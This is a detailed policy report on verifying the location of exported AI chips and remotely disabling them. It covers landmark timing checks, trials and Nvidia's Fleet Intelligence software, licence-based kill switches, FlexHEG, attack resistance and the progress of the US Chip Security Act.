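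Setting *p* to zero is the cautious choice. If the server's operator were sure that signing always took at least 1 millisecond, the vacuum limit would shrink to 450 km. But if the chip could sign faster, that limit would be too small and might exclude the chip's real location. The drawback of setting *p* to zero is that signing time counts as travel time, so a chip that took 20 milliseconds to sign would seem up to 3,000 km further away than it was.

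A reply after 40 milliseconds means the chip is at most 6,000 km away if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 4,000 km at its speed in fibre. Both ranges include Shenzhen, but the chip could just as well be in Singapore on a slow connection. A fast reply can rule out distant places, but a slow one doesn't show whether the chip is near or far, because internet traffic often takes long detours. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, and about 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away.

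A regulator can also use the distance between the chip and the nearest forbidden territory to calculate the longest acceptable round-trip time, as *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post, does. For a chip in Singapore, that territory is probably the Chinese island of Hainan, a little under 2,000 km away. If the landmark is close to the chip's declared site, a reply within about 13 milliseconds rules out China even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Gdansk, Poland, would have to reply within two-thirds of a millisecond, because the Russian territory of Kaliningrad is only about 100 km away.

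### Vacuum speed or fibre speed

Using the speed of light in a vacuum makes the test harder to cheat, because no signal can travel faster. A smuggler might exceed the fibre speed with a radio or laser link. But using the vacuum speed also makes the test harder for honest owners to pass.

An example from IAPS uses public measurements of delays between data centres, not replies from chips. A signal between a company's chip in Tokyo and the nearest landmark, in Osaka, takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. At fibre speed, the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. For a second chip, secretly in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds each way. That chip could be up to 4,848 km away, so China remains possible and officials have a reason to investigate.

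At vacuum speed, the limit for the Tokyo chip rises to about 1,400 km. Shanghai is within that limit, at about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the honest chip would also fail the test. After trying the method on real delay measurements, IAPS thought that honest chips might fail more than half the time at vacuum speed. The simplest remedy is a closer landmark, and one in Tokyo would probably have cleared the Tokyo chip at either speed.

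### Adding landmarks

Each reply places the chip within a circle around the landmark that received it, and the chip must be inside all the circles. Suppose the Singapore server is out of order, and the chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 6 milliseconds and one in Jakarta in 12. At fibre speed, the circles have radii of 600 km and 1,200 km. The chip could be in Singapore, which is inside both circles, but not in Hat Yai in southern Thailand, which is inside only the first.

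The overlap can still be large, and researchers have looked for ways to shrink it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a review, describes using each landmark's past measurements to estimate how likely the chip is to be in each area. A later, unsigned design has the same title as IAPS's paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. In that design, the landmarks would time signals to one another to measure how delay relates to distance in their region. They would then set the maximum distance for each delay to cover about 95% of these measurements.

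This gives smaller areas, but the limit is no longer physical. About one measurement in twenty falls outside it, and a smuggler can try to cause this by leasing "dark fibre", a cable that carries no other traffic. Replies over such a cable arrive sooner than expected, so the chip seems closer than it is. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Even the higher figure is less than the price of five chips at $25,000 each. Dark fibre does not help against a limit calculated at the full speed of light in fibre.

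The statistical methods work fairly well on ordinary computers. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* reports that researchers achieved accuracy within 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United States with 450.

Ruling out forbidden countries takes fewer landmarks. IAPS expected several dozen to cover the world, with more of them in East Asia and eastern Europe, and expected the system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar estimates $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, plus up to $1 million to develop the firmware. Both estimates are small compared with the value of the chips, since the highest figure would buy about 500 of them.

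### Trials on AI chips

Supporters of location checks often mention a prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips. Erich Grunewald, who wrote the 2026 paper with Avellar, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that working prototypes exist. The 2026 paper calls the prototype "rudimentary" and gives no distances or error rates. The demonstration is some evidence that an H100 can take part in a timed exchange of signals, but it doesn't show how often the resulting location would be correct.

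Alpay and Alpay (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPUs from cloud companies and tested whether a customer could check where the machines were. For two of the machines, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices with published positions. They also checked each result against decoys, false locations that a good test should reject.

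| Machine | Landmarks with a result | Tightest limit | Result | Decoys rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 169 | 79 km | within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| Machine in Sofia | 30 of 48 tried | 3,168 km | right continent only | 9 of 10 |

Most of the difference comes from how quickly the best-placed landmark got an answer. For the B200 chip, the nearest landmark measured a delay of 0.79 milliseconds, which puts it within 79 km at fibre speed. In the Sofia run, the tightest limit corresponds to a delay of about 32 milliseconds, and the test wrongly accepted Reykjavik as a possible location. (The paper counts eleven decoys in that run, but one of the eleven sites listed is Sofia itself.) Alpay and Alpay ruled out Reykjavik using other evidence, such as which company ran the machine's internet connection.

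In the B200 run, one of the 169 landmarks reported a reply that was physically impossible for its registered position, probably because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. Alpay and Alpay discarded that landmark because it contradicted the other 168. A system with only one or two landmarks near each chip could not have spotted the mistake so easily.

These results show that public landmarks can locate a machine well enough for most export rules when a landmark is nearby. But three machines are too few to estimate how often honest owners would fail the test, and none of the three owners is known to have been trying to cheat. The decoys listed for the Sofia run were mostly on other continents, which makes them easier to reject than a site just across a border. If signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, even the B200's delay of 0.79 milliseconds only places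 it within about 119 km of the landmark, which is not precise enough to distinguish Gdansk from Kaliningrad.

A bigger weakness is that Alpay and Alpay timed the server's network connection, not a signed reply from the chip, so a smuggler could put an ordinary computer at the claimed site to answer the landmarks. To address this, they propose identifying the chip with a program that measures tiny differences in how long parts of the GPU take to reach its memory. The pattern of differences barely changed on one GPU during six hours at full load.

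The fingerprint identifies the chip but doesn't seem to show where it is. One full survey of the B200's memory took about 2.5 seconds, hundreds of times longer than a signal needs to travel between Singapore and Shenzhen, so a computer in Singapore could apparently answer the timed messages while a chip in Shenzhen supplied the fingerprint. The two GPUs that Alpay and Alpay told apart were different models, so their test doesn't show that the method can distinguish two B200s.

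### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia could run a much larger trial because it has the chips, customers and servers to do so. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed software that could indicate which country a chip was in. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which summarises the report, the software infers the location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services do. That month, Nvidia presented the software as an optional tool for managing data centres and said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking or kill switches. As Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted at the time, a smuggler could decline to install it.

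The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data about the chips to Nvidia. Its code is public, and it can only read the server's settings, so it cannot switch a chip off. According to Nvidia, the chip signs a statement about its identity and firmware, which Nvidia's servers check daily or on request. Fleet Intelligence offers these signed statements only for Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and the newer Vera Rubin generation. That excludes the older H100 and H200, which feature in the Super Micro, Texas and Florida smuggling cases.

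Nvidia's description in May does not explain how the service works out a location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the service uses server data and communication delays. Without knowing the number and position of Nvidia's landmarks, or its error rates, outsiders can't judge whether the result is a hard limit on where a chip could be or only a good guess.

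On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. It added that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA staff would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring programme to become official partners.

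These rules give the companies a commercial reason to keep the software running. That reason is weaker for a buyer who needs nothing more from Nvidia or who gets chips through a reseller. Still, 100,000 GPUs are enough for a serious test. Nvidia could ask customers whose sites its staff had already visited to take part, then publish how many of their chips passed, failed or did not respond.

### What a reliable answer requires

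The method depends on the key staying in the chip. If a smuggler extracts it, a computer beside the landmark can sign as the chip, and the timing no longer shows where the chip is. The server's ordinary processor is a possible weak point, because most AI chips can't handle the exchange on their own. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which names no author, would let that processor pass on messages the chip has signed, but requires that it be unable to copy the key or create signatures itself.

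The landmarks must also report delays accurately. IAPS cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. If a test clears a chip on any fast reply, attackers could defeat it by controlling only one landmark. For example, a hacked server in Singapore could clear a chip in Shenzhen by reporting a delay of 4 milliseconds. Requiring fast replies at two landmarks with different operators would make this harder, but it would double the number of landmarks needed near each site.

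Network quality mostly affects honest owners. Congestion and detours can slow a message but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the unsigned design has each landmark send about twenty messages and keep the fastest result. But some internet companies route domestic traffic through other countries, and some cloud companies' private networks add delays. The design therefore favours landmarks with direct connections to the companies that serve the chips' owners.

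A smuggler can also add delay deliberately. IAPS describes an experiment in which attackers did this to move a machine's estimated location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. This works against systems that estimate the most likely location. If a system instead requires a reply within a fixed time, added delay can only make the chip fail the check.

Finally, the checks require regular contact with the chips, so owners must let the messages through firewalls that normally block them. Each reply shows only where the chip was at that moment, so the system cannot reveal a move to China before the next check.

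### Satellites and inspections

Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing, often to within a few metres, but easier to fool. IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. GPS signals also often fail to get through data-centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Internet addresses are no more reliable, according to Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*.

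The unsigned design suggests using signals from Europe's Galileo satellites at sites near borders, where timing is weakest. Owners would have to install an antenna. Receivers can authenticate these signals, which makes them harder to forge, but an owner could still keep the antenna and the chip in different places, much as someone could separate the phone from the machine in Taiwan's check on machine tools.

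Inspections also work on chips in storage. Avellar rates them as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. Avellar suggests attestation from some of the chips while they are switched on, to guard against dummies like those in the Super Micro case. Video checks are cheaper. An auditor can tell staff which rack to open and ask them to hold up a code, which makes it harder, though not impossible, to show old or AI-generated footage.

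Avellar's paper also discusses asking owners to send in chips chosen at random by serial number within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner has diverted 100 of its 1,000 chips and officials ask for 20, they have an 88% chance of naming at least one diverted chip. The owner might still fetch it in time, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. Avellar would require owners to use an established courier, which makes a quick return from China riskier.

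According to the paper, such requests should be a light burden because data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. But a sample of 20 chips in 1,000 is 2%, more than four times that rate, so the burden would be light only if officials made requests rarely or accepted smaller samples.

These methods can be combined. Avellar recommends running delay checks continuously and sending inspectors or asking for video when something looks wrong. This would be a sensible use of a cheap test that is often inconclusive.

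### When a chip stops answering

A smuggler who cannot fake a fast reply will probably not let the chip reply at all, but honest owners' chips also stop replying at times, such as during repairs. Officials therefore need a way to tell the two cases apart without accusing many honest owners or letting any smuggler evade the check by disconnecting a chip.

Suppose officials check 100,000 chips. Smugglers hold 1,000 of them and never let them respond, and 5% of the honest chips fail or miss the check for ordinary reasons. Officials would get 5,950 alerts, about one in six of them for a smuggled chip. If the honest failures were all temporary and independent of each other, a second check a few days later would cut them from 4,950 to about 250, and about four in five of the remaining alerts would be for smuggled chips.

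The unsigned design recommends this kind of repetition, over hours or days, before anyone flags a chip. Repetition helps when congestion causes the delay, but not when a data centre's traffic always takes a long route, because chips that are where they should be will still fail every time. In that case, the landmark's operator needs to find a closer site, or an inspector needs to visit once and record the normal delay. A later change in that delay would be a reason to look again, although a new internet connection could also cause it.

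Officials can also learn more from groups of chips than from single ones. If most owners have 2% of their chips offline at any time, an owner of 1,000 chips should have about 20 offline. If 400 were offline, officials would have reason to ask why, even if each chip could plausibly be under repair. Owners could report in advance when they expect chips to be offline, as the unsigned design proposes for chips that they resell or take out of service.

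Some proposals would also slow or disable a chip after missed checks. Smugglers would then gain less by keeping a chip offline, because it would eventually stop being useful. But a fault in the landmark network could also slow or disable chips in every data centre that depends on it, and attackers would have a reason to flood the landmarks with traffic. Most such attacks last only hours, according to the unsigned design, so a deadline of several weeks would outlast them. However, smugglers would get the same weeks of use, and an honest data centre with a poor connection could still lose the use of its chips. The unsigned design would therefore delay automatic penalties until thorough tests have shown that the checks are accurate and secure. The trials so far are much too small to show this.

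## Security studies of disabling chips remotely

A location check can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but it doesn't stop the chip from computing. Since 2024, researchers have designed several ways to disable chips remotely. Most of this work is design rather than testing, so it provides more evidence on how a lock could be built and attacked than on how well one would perform.

### Three designs

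The simplest design is a command to stop. An authority writes a message that names the chip and signs it with a secret key. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored inside it, then shuts down. But the owner controls the chip's connection and can block the message. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable way to turn a chip off remotely is to give it a permission that expires.

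*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an operating-licence system that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. A regulator signs a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the file is meant for it and rejects any licence number it has already used. It then counts down the allowance as it runs, and halts at zero until it receives another licence. The sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 7.7 days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

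The third design builds the check into the chip's circuits. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential step, such as adding numbers or routing data. The block produces a random number, which the owner sends to the authority. The authority returns a licence valid only for that number. The licence tops up the block's allowance, and each operation uses some of it. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its step, which spoils the chip's results.

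| Design | Who holds the signing key | What happens offline | How to reverse a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut-off command | The chipmaker or a government | The chip keeps working | Send a signed command to restart, unless the shutdown did lasting damage |
| Licence in firmware | One regulator, or several signing together | The chip works until its allowance runs out | Issue a new licence, which the owner can load by hand |
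| Security blocks | One or more authorising bodies | The same, but every restart needs new permission | Issue new licences; a flaw in the blocks themselves may be impossible to repair |

The 2024 design gives the key to a regulator because a chipmaker might fear the bad publicity of refusing its customers. The chipmaker could still distribute the licences and would keep its own key for signing firmware. Anyone who stole that firmware key could write firmware that ignored licences.

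### A 30-day licence on a chip moved on day 5

Suppose a regulator issues a licence for 30 days of continuous work. The owner runs the chip for five days, unplugs it and ships it to a forbidden data centre, where it arrives on day 19. How long the chip can work there depends on whether the licence limits operating time or calendar time.

| What the licence counts | Work left on arrival | Licence runs out |
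|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles, with the remainder lost when the power goes off | None | Day 5 |
| Clock cycles, with the remainder saved | 25 days | Day 44 |
| Calendar days, on a clock that runs while the chip is unplugged | 11 days | Day 30 |

Petrie's firmware design follows the first row. It penalises smugglers but also honest owners, who would lose 20 days of permitted use if the power failed on day 10. To avoid interruptions, the chip could store several licences in advance. A smuggler with one spare licence could then use the chip for another 30 days, until day 49. The regulator could limit stockpiling by asking for signed proof that a chip had used its previous licence before issuing the next.

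In all three cases, the chip keeps working as long as the regulator keeps renewing its licence, and the smuggler will presumably keep applying for renewals without reporting that the chip has moved. The regulator has to learn of the move another way, such as through an inspection or a location check. If it finds out on day 12, it can refuse the next licence but cannot withdraw the current one. Requiring a location check with every renewal would remove the need for a tip-off, and a chip that failed the check would stop working when its current licence expired.

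Shorter licences would reduce the smuggler's remaining time, but in the firmware design the chip must keep a permanent record of the licences it has used. Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If each licence took one bit, 100 bits would last five years at one licence every 18 days, with none left for restarts. Security blocks that use fresh random numbers do not need such a record, so daily licences would be practical.

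### From the 2024 estimates to FlexHEG

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chipmakers could build adequately secure operating licences with 18 months to four years of work. Much of the technology already existed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes, for example, that Intel sells processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence. But a smuggler of AI chips would have much more to gain from breaking such a lock than Intel's customers do.

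That review also describes a study published the same month by RAND, an American research institute. The researchers divided a licensing system into the licence, a meter that measures use and a "throttle" that limits the chip when the licence runs out. The throttle could, for example, slow only the links between chips, which would hamper the training of large models but leave each chip useful for smaller jobs.

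Petrie's firmware paper gave the shortest timeline. It suggested that a chipmaker could have a proof of concept in three months, a sturdier version in six and licences on working chips within a year, which would have been spring 2025. Nvidia's H100 already seemed to have the necessary security features. But the estimate assumed a willing chipmaker, and in December 2025 Nvidia was still assuring customers that its chips had no kill switch.

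Later proposals paid more attention to that problem. In December 2024, CNAS called for public research funding and a promise to chipmakers that new export restrictions would not apply to hardware with agreed security features. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests phasing in the requirements, because chips could support delay-based location checks fairly soon but some other mechanisms might need years of research.

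The most ambitious plan is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world and seals both in an enclosure that wipes their secret keys if anyone breaks in. The second processor could enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on the computing power used to train one model. It could also require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if the owner did not install it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEG modules conceptual and recommends working on operating licences in parallel.

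In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) guess that data centres would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if political leaders strongly supported the plan. Nobody has measured what the equipment would cost.

The paper estimates that adding the feature to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers had started when the paper appeared in April 2025, they would have finished between late 2028 and early 2033. But the paper also says that FlexHEG probably needs to be in large-scale use by 2027 to reach its full potential. Only a firmware update or an add-on part, which the paper estimates would take two to four years, had much chance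 of meeting that date, and both are less secure.

Each security block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. But chipmakers would have to include them in a new design, which takes years, and fitting thousands of them around the chip's other circuits could complicate that work.

### Resistance to a state with a laboratory

CNAS distinguishes three kinds of opponent: those who will spend little and badly want to avoid detection, those who will spend a lot but still want to avoid detection, and those who will spend a lot and do not care whether they are detected. A state that has openly seized a data centre belongs to the third group, and no study has shown that a lock on an AI chip would withstand an attack by such a state.

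Petrie makes no such claim for the firmware design. He accepts that physical attacks could defeat it, but thinks they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. His embedded design is mainly meant to withstand a secret billion-dollar project by a non-state group, and he treats withstanding a state as a more ambitious goal. The FlexHEG papers do call for resistance to states, but as a requirement for engineers to meet.

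The nearest evidence comes from the small security processors that banks and others use to protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne count four devices on sale with the highest American rating for physical protection. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM model, and it is unclear how well the current ones would withstand an attack by a state. It is also unclear whether their protection would suit AI chips, which use hundreds of watts, because a sealed enclosure tends to trap heat.

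Research on processors already in data centres is less encouraging. Many have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area meant to keep programs and keys secret even from someone who controls the rest of the machine. Researchers have broken some of these protections with physical attacks, including WireTap and Battering RAM. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a forum post, argues that such attacks reflect weak demand for security rather than a basic limit of the technology. Intel, for instance, included a stronger protection for memory but later removed it because it slowed the processor down.

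If that argument is right, makers of future chips could protect them better by giving up a little speed. It applies less to chips already sold, because a software update cannot add physical defences. A regulator should therefore assume that a well-equipped owner can eventually get a secret out of a chip. This matters most for location checks and attestation, which depend on a secret key inside the chip. A licence check can work without one, because the chip needs only the authority's public key, which the owner may read but must not be able to change.

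The tamper-evident chips that CNAS proposed could make up for some of this weakness where owners admit inspectors. An owner who tampered with most of 10,000 chips would have trouble hiding it from an inspector who examined even a small sample. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would also be simpler to build than one that destroys its keys.

### One broken chip or a whole class

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, so an attacker who spends months in a laboratory on a single chip gains very little. The firmware paper, following RAND, therefore prioritizes attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on many chips.

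Giving each chip its own identity key helps to keep attacks expensive. If all chips shared a key, an attacker who extracted it once could impersonate any of them, whereas hiding 1,000 smuggled chips with unique keys from a location check takes 1,000 extractions. If each extraction cost $10,000, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be $10 million, for chips worth about $25 million at the manufacturer's price. On Epoch AI's estimates, smugglers might add $12.5 million to $25 million to that price, so the attack could still be profitable, although unique keys would slow the smugglers and reduce their profit.

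Putting many security blocks on each chip has a similar effect. If an attacker could get past any one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting past all the blocks on a chip with 10,000 of them would be about one in 22,000. But this assumes that each attempt is independent. If all the blocks had the same design error, one method might get past every block on every chip.

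The main way to lose control of a whole class of chips is through a weakness they share. A flaw in one firmware release could expose every chip that still accepts that release, and a stolen licensing key would let the thief write valid licences for any chip that accepts the key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, so that a stolen key exposes only the batches that use it. He also suggests putting several types of block on each chip, some using different cryptography or none.

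The 2025 review assumes that an AI chip is useful for about three years, so attackers would have to find new flaws in each generation if the maker had fixed the old ones. A relocation lock on a machine tool, by contrast, may have to last for decades.

### Whether the lock is on the same piece of silicon

The owner of a machine tool can remove its lock by replacing the controller, which is a separate part, as some Russian arms companies plan to do. This wouldn't work on an AI chip if its control functions are on the same piece of silicon as its computing circuits. Replacing them would mean manufacturing a new chip, and a buyer who could do that would have little need for smuggled ones.

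The comparison changes if the lock is a separate part on the circuit board or in the server. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could more easily disconnect a part added later, and that someone could divert chips from the supply chain before the part was fitted. Some evidence suggests that people would go to this trouble. In November 2023, according to press reports cited in the review, assembly lines were rebuilding consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. If a workshop found a way round a separate lock, it could use the same modified board design for thousands of chips.

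Designers can make such parts harder to swap by pairing them, so that each works only with the other. They can also seal the parts in one enclosure. Both measures make a separate lock more like an integrated one, but the owner can still attack the connection between the parts.

Putting everything on one piece of silicon has drawbacks. Only the chipmaker can do it, it does nothing for chips already sold, and outsiders have a harder time checking for hidden functions. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the control circuits a distinct block whose design the maker publishes. Even then, sharing a piece of silicon protects only against physical removal. If the lock runs as firmware, a firmware flaw can open it without anyone touching the hardware.

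A well-integrated lock on a chip should be much harder to replace than a machine tool's controller. The advantage is smaller for the designs governments could have soonest, because those rely on firmware or added parts.

### Stolen keys, failed renewals and locked machines

Critics of remote disablement say that a central key would attract every hostile intelligence service. If the chips obey shut-off commands, a thief with the key can turn them off. If the chips need licences to run, the thief can keep smuggled chips running but can't use the key to stop anyone else's. To stop licensed chips, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or block renewals until the current licences ran out. The chipmaker's firmware key is dangerous under any design, because malicious firmware could shut chips down or keep smuggled ones running.

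Attackers can stop a machine tool without using an official off-switch. In 2022 the security company Trend Micro reported tests of CNC controllers from Haas, Okuma, Heidenhain and Fanuc. Its researchers found that an intruder on a factory's network could halt production, for example by setting off false alarms or by using ransomware, which locks a system until the owner pays. These attacks used ordinary features of networked controllers, not relocation locks. They support the critics' view that hackers would use any means of stopping a machine against its owner. But the intruder had to reach each factory's network, whereas one stolen shut-off key could work on every chip that accepted it.

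Errors may be a more common problem than attacks. According to the review, even rare false alarms add up in a large data centre. If a fault wrongly blocked one chip in 10,000 each day, a site with 100,000 chips would lose ten a day, and a single missing chip can interrupt a training run that uses thousands. A false alarm from a tamper sensor that destroys the chip would be worse, because it could not be undone. The FlexHEG design keeps that sensor separate from the second processor so that no one can set it off remotely.

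A failure in the licensing service could affect far more chips. Suppose chips have 30-day licences that expire on different days, and the service breaks down for three days. If owners renew only at the last moment, about a tenth of all chips will stop. A hospital that may never have known it depended on these licences might lose software that reads scans because its cloud company's licences had lapsed. If owners renew ten days early, no chip will stop, but a smuggler could hold up to 40 days of permission.

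Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip without a licence could fall back on a few permitted uses. It might still work in small groups of chips, or run AI models that the authorities had already approved as safe, which could include the hospital's software. But the authorities could not reliably make owners update the fallback rules, so any loophole in them might last as long as the chip.

Allies worry that the keyholder might cut them off on purpose. One remedy is to let any of several governments issue a licence, so that no single government can stop an ally's chips, but then the most lenient one effectively decides who gets a licence. If every government has to sign, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. Requiring two signatures out of three is a reasonable compromise, since the system would survive the theft, loss or misuse of one key. It would not reassure a country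 that trusted none of the three, and Chinese officials already suspect that foreign chips contain hidden switches.

### Heim's reservations

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing power who co-wrote the RAND study, has cautioned against relying too heavily on such mechanisms. They would take years to reach most of the chips in use, and owners with physical access would have years to look for a way around them. The later studies largely support both points. Supporters of the mechanisms reply that the long wait is a reason to start early. CNAS argued that governments could have the features built in and leave them unused until they were needed. That would save time in a crisis, but buyers would have to trust that nobody would misuse the dormant lock.

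Heim also favours renting out chips through the cloud, which needs no lock because the cloud company can cut off a customer. In *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, an article for CNAS, Egan and Heim argue that selling the chips outright reduces America's lead in AI for little benefit. Petrie and Aarne agree that cloud companies could do the checking within one country, but doubt that rival states would find an intermediary they all trusted with their AI work.

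Their reply is persuasive for a treaty between rivals, but export controls need less trust because one government sets the rules and can enforce them on its own cloud companies. Renting out access to chips can therefore provide much of the control of an operating licence now. It does not help with chips that buyers or smugglers already hold.

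## How governments, chipmakers and buyers have responded

The Chip Security Act, which US lawmakers first proposed in May 2025, would require exported chips to have some way of showing where they are. It would not require a way to turn them off, so it is weaker than the locks researchers were designing for AI chips. The American chip industry has still opposed it, and China has treated the ideas behind it as a reason to distrust chips already on sale.

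### What the Chip Security Act would require

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). That August its sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered a detailed draft as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) covers the advanced chips in certain entries of the American export control list, along with computers that contain them. It excludes products not marketed for AI data centres, such as gaming hardware, even though workshops can convert gaming hardware for data-centre use.

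Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered product before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. The draft gives these examples:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the US, or by its subsidiaries, that all the chips are accounted for, if the company keeps continuous and secure control of them
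- pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that the Commerce Secretary decides can verify location "with significant confidence"

The first option would allow checks like the one in the Super Micro case, in which the defendants allegedly showed a Commerce Department officer dummy servers. The second would suit American cloud companies with data centres abroad, since they could vouch for their own chips.

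Anyone with an export licence or other authorisation would also have to report promptly credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. This duty could matter more than the location checks. Prosecutors say Super Micro dropped Megaspeed as a customer. If it had credible information about diversion at the time, the draft would have required it to tell the government as well. But the duty would not apply to a smuggler who never sought authorisation, and the location requirement has a similar gap for chips that smugglers buy inside the US.

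In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee changed the main requirement so that the mechanism must, as far as practicable, reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted to "destinations of concern". Exporters might therefore only have to show that a chip was not in China, rather than which building it was in, and a ping can often show that a chip was not in China.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, as the dummy servers illustrate. Commerce would choose among the permitted methods and could presumably require surprise visits without a change in the law.

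### Kill switches and later additions

No version of the bill makes remote disablement a condition of export. The original text came closest, as it would have required Commerce to study ways of modifying illicitly acquired chips and of verifying what chips were being used for, according to a July 2025 markup, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). Huizenga's August draft requires neither study. The July markup also doubled the time Commerce would have to impose the first requirement, from 180 days to a year.

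The August draft also states that nothing in it requires Commerce to demand a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a device work only within a permitted area). It does not require location checks built into the hardware either. CSIS describes a draft that would prohibit features that disable a chip without due process. The August wording is weaker, because it means only that Commerce does not have to require a kill switch and leaves open whether Commerce may.

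That matters because the draft provides for later additions. Commerce would have two years to assess how to improve the mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use of a chip, and two more years to require any improvements it had identified. If the president signed such a law on 31 December 2026, the latest deadlines for exporters would be the end of 2027 for a first mechanism and the end of 2030 for the improved ones. Commerce could move faster, but on this schedule a chip exported in 2027 would probably be near the end of its useful life before the improvements became compulsory.

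Some supporters of the Chip Security Act do want locks. Before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had worked as a particle physicist and designed chips, was planning legislation to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The bill he later cosponsored dropped that idea, but Newsroom America reports that he intends to introduce stricter legislation in 2027. It would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and the licence would be checked before a chip could connect.

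### From committee to the defence bill

The House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the legislation-tracking site wtfvote.us. Supporters looked for a faster way to make the bill law by using the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes nearly every year.

In July the Chip Security Act was reportedly in the Senate manager's amendment to the defence bill, a package of changes put together by the senators in charge of the bill. The package also contained two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in sales of AI chips to countries such as China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict their exports of chipmaking equipment. The administration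 had not publicly taken a position on any of the bills.

The Chip Security Act was included in the package, but at the start of December 2026 it was not law, and its chances depended on the defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In mid-November the three chip bills were still only under consideration for the Senate's version, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

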